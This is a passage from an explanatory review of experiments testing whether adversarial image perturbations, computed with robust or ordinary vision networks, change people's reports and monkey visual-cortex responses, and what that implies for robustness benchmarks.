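The average lapse rate was 4.9%, which would turn an observed 60% into 62.5%. The correction therefore matters little to the results.

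### What people reported at a budget of 30

The guide model trained at a budget of 3 had the largest effect. When its untargeted perturbations had an L2 norm of 30, about 90% of people's answers failed to name the original animal, compared with 11.6% for unaltered photographs. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary guide model changed people's answers very little.

The 90% figure does not by itself show that people saw a different animal. If a perturbation only made the picture unrecognizable, people guessing at random among the nine categories would miss the original one 89% of the time.

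The targeted perturbations are better evidence. At a budget of 30, people chose the target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. With unaltered photographs, people made mistakes 11.6% of the time, spread over eight wrong categories, so they chose each wrong category about 1.5% of the time on average.

Neither the ordinary guide model nor blending had this targeted effect. Two photographs in this collection are typically about 130 apart in L2 norm, so blending with a budget of 30 moves one less than a quarter of the way to the other. Perturbations made with the adversarially trained guide model had a much greater effect within the same budget because they changed the image in a better direction.

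The effect also held for other starting images. People chose the target 51% of the time when the researchers started from photographs of the same nine kinds of animal taken from another source, and 55% when they started from arbitrary pictures, including some from social media. Perturbations towards nine other targets, such as koala and octopus, also worked, though less well. The researchers defined each of these targets by the guide model's average internal response to 60 example photographs.

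People chose the target 70% of the time when the starting picture was random noise, compared with 60% for photographs. Yet the perturbed noise often didn't look convincingly like the target. People couldn't answer "none of these", so they might have chosen "crab" only because the picture looked more like a crab than like the other eight animals. Some of the target choices for photographs may have been made for the same reason, and the researchers did not ask participants how confident they were.

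### More time to look

Elsayed and colleagues had found that perturbations had little effect on people with time to look, and wondered whether feedback in the visual cortex protects such viewers. Gaziv and colleagues tested the role of time by showing images with a perturbation budget of 20 for 17 to 800 milliseconds. The share of answers that no longer named the original animal stayed about the same between 100 and 800 milliseconds, and was modestly higher or no different at shorter exposures.

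This is evidence against the idea that unhurried viewers are safe because the brain has time to correct a first impression. It fits better with Elsayed and colleagues' other explanation, that unhurried people are vulnerable to perturbations that the study's ordinary guide models could not find. But 800 milliseconds is still only a glance. A simpler explanation is that the picture really has come to resemble another animal, so looking longer only confirms it.

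### Whether 30 is a small budget

*Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* gives two reasons for treating budgets up to 30 as small. First, people tolerate random noise of that size. According to the paper's supplement, they made mistakes on 13.4% of photographs with random noise of norm 30 and on 11.6% of clean ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Second, the median distance between natural photographs was about 132, more than four times a budget of 30.

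People's tolerance of random noise is very weak evidence of how they would respond to a computed perturbation of the same norm. In a space with n dimensions, random noise of norm r moves the picture by only about r/√n along any one chosen direction. With a norm of 30 and 150,528 dimensions, that is 30/388, or about 0.08. A computed perturbation can move the picture the full 30 in that direction.

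The distance between photographs is also a doubtful standard, because much of it comes from differences in background, lighting and position rather than in which animal is present. A perturbation with a norm of 30 can change every value in a patch of 86 × 86 pixels by a fifth of the full scale. Such a patch covers about 15% of the picture and could contain an animal's whole head, so some of the perturbed pictures may no longer show the original animal.

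Compared with the budgets that researchers use to test classifiers, 30 is large, as the table shows.

| L2 norm | Typical change per value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 2/255 | Training budget of the most effective guide model |
| about 6 | 4/255 | Largest L2 norm that the usual ImageNet L-infinity budget allows |
| about 9 | about 6/255 | Perturbation size at which people first chose the target more than 10% of the time |
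| 20 | about 13/255 | Test of viewing times |
| 30 | about 20/255 | 90% of answers left the original category, and 60% went to the target |
| about 132 | about 87/255 | Median distance between two natural photographs |

*Pictures are 224 × 224 pixels in colour, on a 0 to 1 pixel scale.*

### Effects at the smallest budgets

The existence-proof argument depends more on what happens near an L2 norm of 3 than at 30, because researchers commonly train and test robust ImageNet classifiers at the smaller size. A classifier that failed at 30 but not at 3 would still count as very robust by current standards.

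Gaziv and colleagues compared their guide models by finding the smallest budget at which people chose the target category more than 10% of the time. That budget was about 9 for the model trained at 3 and about 11 for the one trained at 10. Perturbations from the ordinary model never reached the 10% level at budgets up to 30. The model trained at 1 and the blending method did much worse than the models trained at 3 and 10. The model trained at 1 scored 196, which is far outside the range of budgets tested, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact numbers.

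At an L2 of 3, even the best guide model led people to choose the target on fewer than one trial in ten. Untargeted perturbations can push an image toward any wrong category, so they should need a smaller budget, but the researchers reported strong disruption only at budgets well above 3. A perturbation of norm 3, spread evenly, changes each value by about 2/255. That is the smallest budget in the comparison task of Veerabadran and colleagues, where people preferred the version that the networks favoured on 52% of trials.

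The experiment therefore challenges the claim that people keep giving the right label under every perturbation up to 30, provided the original label is still right. It does not show that people often change their answers at the budgets where engineers test classifiers, but it doesn't rule out such changes, because another guide model might find more effective perturbations of that size.

### People compared with a second network

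Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, so the researchers compared people with networks that were also facing a transfer attack. For each guide model, they trained a second network with the same design and training budget but a different random starting point, then showed it and the human participants the same perturbed pictures.

Tiny perturbations made with the ordinary guide model disrupted the second ordinary network but left people almost unaffected. The gap was much narrower with the guide model trained at 3, where people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as the second network did for the same level of disruption.

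If this factor also holds at small budgets, people shown perturbations of norm 3 should make about as many mistakes as the second network makes at norm 1.5, half the budget it was trained to resist. Human vision would then be modestly more robust than this network, a much smaller advantage than the comparison with ordinary classifiers suggests.

The true difference could be even smaller, because the second network shared its design, training pictures and training method with the guide model, and the brain shared none of these. A perturbation computed on one ResNet-50 should transfer better to another ResNet-50 than to a person, so the comparison probably makes people look more robust than they are. Gaziv and colleagues likewise describe their estimates of how common the wormholes are as lower bounds, because they searched for them with imperfect models of human vision.

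Training the guide model against larger perturbations helped only up to a point. The guide model trained against perturbations of size 1 matched people less well than the one trained at size 3. Training at size 10 didn't clearly improve the match, and it produced perturbations that affected people less at a given budget. The researchers concluded that there is probably a best level of adversarial training, though they did not search for the exact value. Nearly all their results come from one network design and one norm, so a different design could produce a stronger effect. They also tried L-infinity perturbations, which seemed to them about as effective, but guide models trained with an L-infinity budget were clearly weaker.

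### Pictures on which classifiers disagree

A classifier divides the space of all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. When a computed change moves both a network's and a person's answer from "dog" to "cat", it has crossed a boundary for each of them. The two boundaries may still be in different places, and the twofold gap suggests that they are. They could also lie close together near photographs and far apart elsewhere.

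One way to compare boundaries is to find pictures that two classifiers label differently and ask people what they see. Their answers must disagree with at least one of the classifiers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) introduced this method in *Controversial stimuli*. They started with random noise and changed it step by step until one network was confident that the picture showed, for example, a cat and not a horse, while another was confident of the opposite.

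They applied the method to seven networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures and asked 60 people to rate how likely it was that each of the ten categories was present. When the method pitted ordinary classifiers against each other, people did not think the resulting pictures contained any of the objects. The two adversarially trained classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary ones. A hybrid network, which had learned what the training pictures look like as well as how to label them, predicted the ratings best over all the pictures, which included some ordinary photographs. On the synthetic pictures alone, the adversarially trained classifiers did about as well as the hybrid.

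No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average rating did. Golan and colleagues concluded that a classifier can resist even large perturbations within a size limit and still label other pictures very differently from people. Robust accuracy is measured only on pictures close to photographs with known labels, so the classifier's boundaries farther away can lie almost anywhere.

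Unrecognisable pictures are a weak test of this idea, however. If two networks give different labels to a picture that looks like noise to people, we learn little about where people would draw the line between a cat and a horse. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues therefore searched for controversial pictures with recognisable content. They used an image generator, trained to produce pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A computer adjusted those numbers, rather than individual pixels, until two classifiers assigned the picture to different categories with high confidence.

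The researchers used four classifiers trained against L-infinity perturbations of 4/255, two of them convolutional networks and two self-attention networks. The classifiers' accuracy under AutoAttack perturbations of the same size was 42% to 62%. They chose eight categories, four animals and four vehicles, and generated 168 pictures for each of the six possible pairs of classifiers, 1,008 in total. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures, choosing with no time limit between the two categories that the classifiers had given. Every picture received ten judgements.

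### Why 50% agreement was unavoidable

Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made to make it disagree with another classifier. A participant's answer matched the majority answer of the nine other people who judged the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. A reader could easily conclude that robust classifiers predict what people see no better than a coin toss.

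But the design guarantees that the classifiers' rates of agreement with people average 50%. Each picture has two possible answers, and the two classifiers behind it always give different ones, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. If people agree with one classifier 58% of the time, they agree with the other 42% of the time. The four figures, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, average 50.0%, as they would for any four classifiers in this design, however closely those classifiers resembled people.

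None of the four classifiers was clearly better than the others at matching people's answers, a result the design did not guarantee. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with as much variation between people as in the real data. That classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of the simulated answers, even on the pictures designed to set it against the others. No classifier came close to that rate with the real answers. In each of the six pairs of classifiers, people's answers divided fairly evenly between the two, with no reliable preference for either.

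Each classifier agreed with people 45% to 55% of the time even on pictures where all ten participants gave the same answer, so inconsistent answers from people do not explain why no classifier stood out. These results are not separate evidence that all four classifiers were poor because, by the same arithmetic, their average on these pictures had to be about 50%.

### Agreement with classifiers that had no part in making the pictures

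Better evidence comes from classifiers that had no part in making the pictures, because the design does not fix their average agreement with people. The researchers tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excluding variants and descendants of the two original classifiers. On all 1,008 pictures, agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, with an average of 67.3%.

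Two people who judged the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. This is lower than the 85% or more for the majority answer, because a majority of nine evens out individual lapses and odd judgements, but it is the fairer comparison for a single classifier. The gap between classifiers and people was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16). Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the classifiers were a little over halfway from guessing to the agreement between two people.

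The robust classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. They therefore had no common way of labeling these pictures that set them apart from people.

The choice of pictures explains part of the disagreement. The researchers kept only pictures that two robust classifiers labeled differently, and these were probably hard for similar classifiers too. The 67.3% figure therefore comes from unusually contentious pictures in eight categories, and agreement on ordinary photographs would presumably be higher.

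These pictures are not small perturbations either, because the computer did not start from a photograph, stay within a pixel budget or have an original label to preserve. A classifier with perfect robust accuracy at 4/255 could still classify many of them differently from people. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether people still label images correctly after small changes. It does show that the classifiers now available as guide models are imperfect stand-ins for human vision, which is a reason to expect them to miss some perturbations that would affect people.

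The researchers found no reliable link between a classifier's robustness, measured as accuracy under an attack similar to AutoAttack, and its agreement with people. Under AutoAttack itself, the 17 classifiers' accuracies ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%. The researchers also found no reliable link between agreement with people and either accuracy on unaltered photographs or network size. With only 17 classifiers, these tests would miss all but a strong relationship, so a weak one remains possible.

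### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Robust accuracy also measures only one kind of mismatch, in which a network responds to changes that people ignore. A network can also fail to respond to changes that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this second kind of mismatch in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

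They borrowed the term "metamer" from colour research, where it means two physically different lights that look identical. To make a model metamer, they recorded a network's response to a photograph at one of its layers, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same response at that layer. Later layers receive only that layer's output, so the network gives the resulting picture and the photograph the same label. If people ignored the same differences as the network, they should recognise the same object in both.

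Participants sorted the pictures into 16 categories. When the researchers matched a network's response to the original photograph at an early layer, the pictures were usually easy to recognise. When they matched it at the last layers of ordinary classifiers, people did little better than guessing, and many of the pictures looked like noise. Because the responses matched, the network necessarily gave these pictures the same label as the original photograph.

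Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in all five vision networks that the researchers first examined. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. Like the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, this shows that adversarial training makes a network respond to pictures more as people do. But people still did not fully recognise the metamers from the late layers of any network, including the adversarially trained ones.

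Whether a network had been adversarially trained mattered much more than how robust it was. Across 26 vision networks, some ordinary and some adversarially trained, more robust networks tended to have more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.73), but most of this correlation came from the difference between the two groups. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically reliable.

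Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks also failed to recognise most of the metamers that people failed to recognise, so each network seems to have its own blind spots, and adversarial training removes some of them. Reznik and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their four classifiers agreed with people only about half the time on pictures designed to make the classifiers disagree with one another, but each agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time on pictures made with the other three.

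People might also have individual weaknesses of this kind. The experiments so far could hardly detect them, because the search for perturbations used no data from the participants and the analysis pooled their answers. Such perturbations can reveal only weaknesses that people share with the guide model. Feather and colleagues doubt that individual weaknesses are inevitable, since changes to a network's training or design can reduce the network's own. They also point out that nobody can test this directly in people, because making a metamer for someone's visual system would require access to its internal responses. Recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys provide a small part of that access.

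## Recordings from the visual cortex

Experiments on people show only which label a person chose, so researchers use electrodes in monkeys' brains to record the activity that comes before such a choice. Most of this work concerns the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the primate visual pathway for recognising objects. An electrode there usually picks up several neurons at once, so researchers speak of a recording site rather than a neuron. They measure a site's response in spikes (electrical pulses) per second shortly after a picture appears.

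Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, used such recordings to attack a visual system more directly than any experiment on people has. They compared IT sites with the units (the individual numbers a network computes) in the last layer of a neural network before its final decision, which they regard as a loose equivalent of IT. If IT is the source of people's apparent robustness, its sites' responses should change much less than those of a network's units when a picture changes slightly.

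### How far a small change can move a site

For a given picture and perturbation budget, Guo and colleagues define a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response that any permitted perturbation can cause. They average this over many pictures and divide by the site's standard deviation, which measures how much its response varies from one clean picture to another:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

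Here r_i(x) is the response of site i to picture x, δ is the perturbation, ε is the L2 budget and σ_i is the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean photographs. Dividing by σ_i allows sites to be compared with network units, because a site's response is measured in spikes per second and a unit's in arbitrary numbers. For example, if σ_i is 40 spikes per second and the worst permitted perturbation changes the response by 20 spikes per second on average, the normalised sensitivity is 0.5.

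The maximum in the formula is hard to find. For a network, Guo and colleagues ran a white-box attack from 100 random starting points for each unit and kept the best result. They could not do this with the monkey, so they built a model of the recorded sites, attacked the model, and used the monkey's responses to improve it.

### Six days of attacking and refitting

The model began as a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 2. The researchers chose it by comparing networks with different training budgets, layer by layer, on three criteria: how similar their responses were to those of IT, how well they predicted IT responses, and how well their perturbations transferred to IT. All three criteria picked the same layer of the same network. The researchers then connected this layer to 21 outputs, one for each recording site. Each day they followed the same steps:

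1. They took a new set of photographs and computed, for each site in the model, the perturbation that should raise or lower its response the most.
2. They showed the clean and perturbed photographs in random order to a monkey that only had to keep looking at the centre of the screen. Each picture lasted 100 milliseconds, and a session took about five hours.
3. They counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.
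4. They retrained the model on the responses to both kinds of picture and used the new version the next day.

This is similar to adversarial training, with the monkey's responses in place of correct labels. Between the second day and the sixth, the data for fitting the model grew from 20,000 to 100,000 samples, and the response change at a budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold. Random noise and blending with another photograph had much smaller effects. The effect grew consistently over the six days, so there is little reason to think the last day's perturbations were the worst possible.

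Noise in the recordings could have exaggerated the result. A site responds slightly differently each time the same picture appears, so the absolute difference between two measurements is above zero even when a perturbation has no effect. To avoid this, the researchers counted a change as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random variation then tends to cancel out, and any wrong prediction lowers the estimate.

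### IT sites compared with network units

On the last day the researchers tested 42 new pictures per site at each L2 budget, which ranged from 1 to 10. The 21 IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the usual view that primate vision is far more robust than an ordinary classifier. But the units of two networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

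Only the networks were tested with a white-box attack, so the sensitivity measured at the monkey's recording sites is a lower bound. This strengthens the conclusion that these sites are at least as sensitive to perturbations as the units of a robust network.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The paper describes recordings from 21 sites in a single monkey, a tiny sample of a region with about 10 million neurons. The network units came from the last layer before the decision, although the researchers' screening had found that an earlier layer resembled IT most closely. The result also depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which differs between sites and units for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as the choice of clean pictures. The tenfold difference from the ordinary network is probably too large for these choices to explain, but the slight difference from the robust networks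 could easily change.

### Changing a site's preferred category

Guo and colleagues found the ImageNet categories to which each of 17 IT sites responded most and least strongly. One site, for example, responded weakly to dogs. The researchers then perturbed photographs from the category that drew the weakest response at each site to raise that response.

For that site, a budget of 2.5 was enough to make the response to a dog photograph as strong as the site's normal response to a preferred picture. The paper is inconsistent about the average budget needed across all sites, giving slightly over 2.5 in the text but 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6, in a figure caption. At a budget of 10, photographs from the least preferred category produced 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for clean photographs from the most preferred category.

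These budgets are much smaller than those that changed what people reported. On a 224 × 224 picture, an L2 norm of 2.5 spread evenly changes each value by about 1.6/255, and a norm of 4 changes it by about 2.6/255. Both are below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, which corresponds to a norm of about 6. The smallest budget in the experiment, 1, is less than the norm of changing a single pixel from black to white (√3, or about 1.73). Yet every site responded more strongly to perturbations as the budget increased from 1 to 10.

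The researchers judged by eye that the perturbed photographs usually didn't look like the category the site preferred. They did not ask people or monkeys to name the pictures. In their one experiment on people, fifty participants saw two pictures in quick succession, each for 100 milliseconds, and said whether they were identical. With a perturbation of norm 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time on trials with two obviously different photographs, so they were paying attention.

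The detection figure shows that a perturbation can be almost invisible to people at a glance and still change the response of a monkey's IT sites. But the paper gives this figure only for a budget of 1, not for 2.5, 4 or 10, so people may well have noticed the perturbations that changed a site's preferred category.

### Steering neurons with robust and ordinary networks

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended the method from single sites to small groups in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. In six experiments with three monkeys, they recorded about ten IT sites at a time. On the first day they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the sites' responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight they computed perturbations meant to move the group's activity in a chosen direction, and on the second day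 they showed the perturbed pictures to the monkey.

The simplest goal was to raise one site's activity without changing the others. In a group of seven sites, perturbations aimed at each of three sites raised that site's activity by averages of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, while the others usually changed little. Four further experiments tried to shift activity in directions that combined several sites. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended shift. The model predicted which directions would be easiest but overestimated how far the activity would move.

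Perturbations strongly affected IT in all three animals, which makes it harder to dismiss the earlier result as a peculiarity of one monkey. But the experiments give no further information about small budgets. The researchers limited the unintended effects on other sites rather than the norm of the perturbation, and the paper does not report how large the perturbations were. It describes them as "nearly imperceptible", but this judgement was based on looking at the pictures rather than on testing observers.

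An adversarially trained network is a much better guide for such experiments than an ordinary one. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. After being fitted to recordings from regions of IT that respond strongly to faces, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. For each of five reliable recording sites, the researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from a version that should lower the site's response to one that should raise it.

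In the first monkey, the correlation between the intended and the measured steps averaged 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31. The changes made with the robust network altered the contours of faces, while those made with the ordinary one mostly altered texture such as hair and fur. The researchers also made pictures for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one, and only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

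The same group later extended the experiments to ten networks and to two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4, as well as IT, in five macaques (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). Adversarially trained networks of two designs consistently changed neurons' responses as intended, though nearly all the networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. Reznik and Sipper cite a full study by Prince and colleagues (2026) as also finding that robust networks control neurons better.

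*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a network can predict neurons' responses well but control them badly. To fit a network to a neuron, researchers usually give each of the network's features a weight and predict the response from the weighted sum. Some features, such as very fine detail, vary little from one natural photograph to another. A wrong weight on such a feature barely affects the predictions, so the fitting procedure does little to correct it. But an attack changes every feature in proportion to its weight, including features that don't affect the neuron.

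A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a neuron responds to only one feature, which has a variance of 1 across photographs. The fitted model correctly gives this feature a weight of 1, but it also gives a weight of 1 to each of 100 irrelevant features, each with a variance of 0.0001 and uncorrelated with all the others. Together these add only 0.01 to the variance of the predictions, which still correlate at 0.995 with the neuron's responses. An attack on the model spreads its budget evenly over all 101 features, so only about a tenth of the budget (1/√101) changes the feature that affects the neuron. The model predicts a change about 100 times larger than the real one.

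If this explanation is right, it also helps explain why perturbations made with ordinary classifiers have so little effect on people. An attack on such a network may mostly change features that the brain hardly uses.

### Brain scans and models of brain scans

Electrode recordings of this kind come almost entirely from animals. In people, researchers mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. Each voxel, the smallest unit of a scan, is a block of tissue containing a very large number of neurons. Several studies combine fMRI with adversarial perturbations, but they test the perturbations on models of the brain, not on the brain itself.

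In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. They fitted 14 ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ones to the responses of brain regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. They ran nearly two million attacks on the fitted models, most of them within an L2 budget of 5, which a pilot experiment suggested was too small for people to notice. The attacks often changed the ordinary models' predictions greatly, but had considerably less effect on the adversarially trained ones. Perturbations computed on one ordinary model often had little effect on another.

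None of the people in the scanner saw a perturbed picture, so the study shows only that models of the visual cortex can be fragile. The researchers write that the effect of perturbations on voxels is unknown. They think a robust model is probably closer to the brain, because they assume that a change people can't see should not change the brain's response. The recordings by Guo and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption, at least for single sites, because monkey IT responded to changes that people could barely detect. The assumption may still hold for voxels if the effects on many neurons average out.

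It is also unclear whether robust networks predict brain scans as well as ordinary ones do. McNeal and Ratan Murty describe the two as similarly accurate, but in an earlier abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* (McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025), adversarial training made the models more robust but less accurate at predicting brain data.

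In a study described in *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, researchers used an image generator to make pictures that a model predicted would strongly activate particular brain regions, and showed them to 12 people in a scanner. The intended regions responded strongly, and more selectively than they did to natural pictures. This suggests that such a model can guide an attack on human visual cortex. However, the pictures were entirely new rather than photographs with a small perturbation, so the study didn't test how small the attack could be.

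### Neurons and people tested on the same pictures

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison between neural responses and what people report, in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They tried to make human faces look like monkey faces, and monkey faces and noise patterns look like human faces. They recorded from the face-selective regions of IT in two monkeys and asked people online to classify the same pictures, with at least a second to view each.

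Their perturbations were far larger than those of Guo and colleagues, with an L2 norm of about 21 to 43 on a 224 × 224 picture, or about 14/255 to 28/255 per value. Guo and colleagues note that at budgets above about 20, an attacker can change what people see just by pasting in a new object. Simply blending the picture with one from the target category was the most effective method in two of the three tasks.

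The hardest task was turning a human face into a monkey face, and the perturbations that worked best on people were computed from a model of monkey neurons. The researchers fitted a ResNet-101 to the responses of 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then searched for image changes that would make the modelled responses resemble those to monkey faces. At the largest perturbation size, people called 64% of the resulting pictures monkey faces. Perturbations computed on 14 ordinary classifiers at once were largely ineffective on both people and the monkeys' neurons, even at this size.

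To decide when the neurons had been "fooled", Yuan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their responses to clean pictures. It told human faces from monkey faces about 98% of the time. They then estimated how large a perturbation must be for half of the altered pictures to pass as the target category:

| Intended change | Monkey neurons | People | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | about 49 | about 42 | about 2 |
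| Monkey face to human face | no reliable estimate | about 36 | about 3 |
| Noise to human face | about 33 | about 13 | about 111 |

*L2 norms for a 224 × 224 colour picture, converted from mean squared errors. The figures for neurons and people are for the most effective method in each task. Those for networks are for perturbations computed on the networks themselves by gradient descent, which was not the most effective method in the noise task. The estimates of 49 and 13 lie outside the range tested.*

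Yuan and colleagues report that the networks' thresholds for the two face tasks were over 100 times lower than those of primates. That ratio is in mean squared error, which grows with the square of the L2 norm. In the L2 norm, the networks' thresholds were about 11 to 19 times lower than people's. The researchers also say the ratio is probably too high, because they could attack the networks far more effectively than they could attack people or monkeys. The comparison did not include adversarially trained networks.

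In the noise task the networks' figure is higher than people's, but it overstates how large a change the networks could withstand, because gradient descent failed to find the best perturbations. Blending the noise with a human face worked better, and replacing the noise with the closest human face, a change of about 66, would have fooled the networks every time. Yuan and colleagues add that the test may have been stricter in this task, because "human face" had to beat all 1,000 other categories. People also tend to see faces in random patterns, and the instructions asked them to look for faces.

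Pictures that changed the neurons' responses also tended to change people's answers, and the correlation was about as high as the consistency of the data allowed. But the method that changed people's answers 64% of the time changed the output of the classifier of neural responses only 19% of the time. Another method changed the classifier's output 21% of the time but was much less effective on people.

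### From a changed neuron to a wrong percept

At large perturbation budgets, neural responses and reports change roughly together. At small ones, monkey IT sites can change their responses considerably, but there is little evidence that people change their answers. Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox and offer two explanations. Primate object recognition may be less robust than it seems, or an unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the population of IT neurons or in a later brain area that receives their output.

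A simple model shows why sensitive sites need not produce wrong answers. Suppose that a later area decides between "cat" and "dog" from a weighted sum of the responses of many sites. A perturbation δ changes the sum by

$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i(\delta)\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i |w_i|\,s_i(x,\varepsilon)$$

where w_i is the weight of site i, Δr_i is the change in its response and s_i is its sensitivity before normalisation. The two sides are equal only if a single perturbation moves every site as far as possible in the harmful direction. Guo and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each site, so their results do not show how far one perturbation can move the sum.

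If each site is sensitive to a different, unrelated pattern of pixels, the attacker must divide the budget among the sites. With N equally sensitive sites of equal weight, each receives 1/√N of the budget, and its response changes 1/√N as much as it would if the attacker targeted it alone. If the later area averages 100 such sites, the worst change in the average is a tenth of the worst change in a single site. A difference between a real cat and a real dog that affects all the sites alike does not shrink, so averaging makes the decision more robust. If the sites are all sensitive to the same pattern, averaging gives no protection.

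In 2025 experiments, Gaziv and colleagues could change the response of one site and leave its neighbours almost unchanged, so the sites do not all respond to the same pattern. They could also shift the responses of several sites together in a chosen direction, which is what an attacker would do after learning how a later area uses signals from IT. The paper doesn't give the norms of the perturbations, and ten sites may be much easier to shift together than the thousands that probably contribute to recognition, so it remains unclear how small such a perturbation could be.

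Gaziv and colleagues also suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. If so, the perturbations may change IT activity in ways that don't affect later areas, leaving no error to correct. That would explain why the perturbed pictures look almost normal, but it rests on the researchers' own impression of the pictures. Some changes in activity do affect later areas. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that electrically stimulating the high-level visual cortex, at sites chosen using a model, significantly changed two monkeys' behaviour in a recognition task. But an electric current can produce patterns of activity that no small change to a picture would, so the result doesn't settle what a perturbed photograph can do.

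Guo and colleagues proposed testing the first explanation, fragile behaviour, by running their loop on people's answers. They would fit a model to the answers, attack it, show people the resulting images and refit it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did not refit their models this way in their 2023 experiment, and their best guide model needed a perturbation norm of about 9 to make people choose the target more than 10% of the time. If refitting made perturbations 2.7 times as effective, as it did in the monkey, and their effect grew in proportion to the norm, that threshold would fall to about 3, which is within the range used to test classifiers.

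That estimate is speculative, since no data on people support either assumption. The experiment would also be much harder than the one on the monkey. Guo and colleagues recorded graded responses from 21 sites for each picture, whereas a person gives a single label that seldom changes when a perturbation is small. Each trial would therefore provide much less information for training a model of people's answers.

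## How well people classify attacked benchmark images

Computing robust accuracy requires a correct label for every attacked image. Benchmarks reuse the original photograph's label, assuming that no change within the perturbation budget can alter what the picture shows. Gaziv and colleagues' results make that assumption doubtful at an L2 norm of 30, where most people reported a different animal. If it also fails at the budgets engineers use, some answers counted as classifier errors aren't errors, and perfect robust accuracy is the wrong target.

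### Changes that alter the true class

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assume an ideal judge who gives every image its true label, or declines to label it if it shows nothing recognisable. In experiments, a panel of people stands in for the judge. An ordinary adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the judge's, which they call a failure of sensitivity. In a failure of invariance, the classifier ignores a change that matters, for example by still answering "3" after someone has altered a handwritten 3 until the judge reads a 5.

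For an image x with label y, the researchers define the size of the smallest change that gives it a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Here Δ is the change, O is the judge's label, and ⊥ means the judge declines to answer. If the budget is below ε\*(x), no permitted change can turn the image into another class, though some might make it unrecognisable. If the budget is above ε\*(x), a classifier that gives the same answer for every permitted change must disagree with the judge on at least one permitted image.

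This distance varies from picture to picture. It is small for a distant bird in a large sky and much larger for a bird that fills the frame, so any single budget will be too strict for some pictures and too lenient for others. Replacing the norm with a better measure of similarity would be hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure under which images of the same class are always closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification problem, because one could store a labelled example of each class and give each new image the label of the nearest one.

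### Digits redrawn within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which networks had withstood large perturbations. The usual L-infinity budget for MNIST lets each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 77/255, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

The first method limited how many pixels could change but not by how much. To alter an 8, for example, a computer slightly rotated, shifted and stretched the training images of other digits, then searched them for the closest match. It kept only the differences that mattered, such as the strokes whose removal turns an 8 into a 3. Successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of their 784 pixels on average.

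Their second method moved every pixel as far towards the aligned digit as an L-infinity budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

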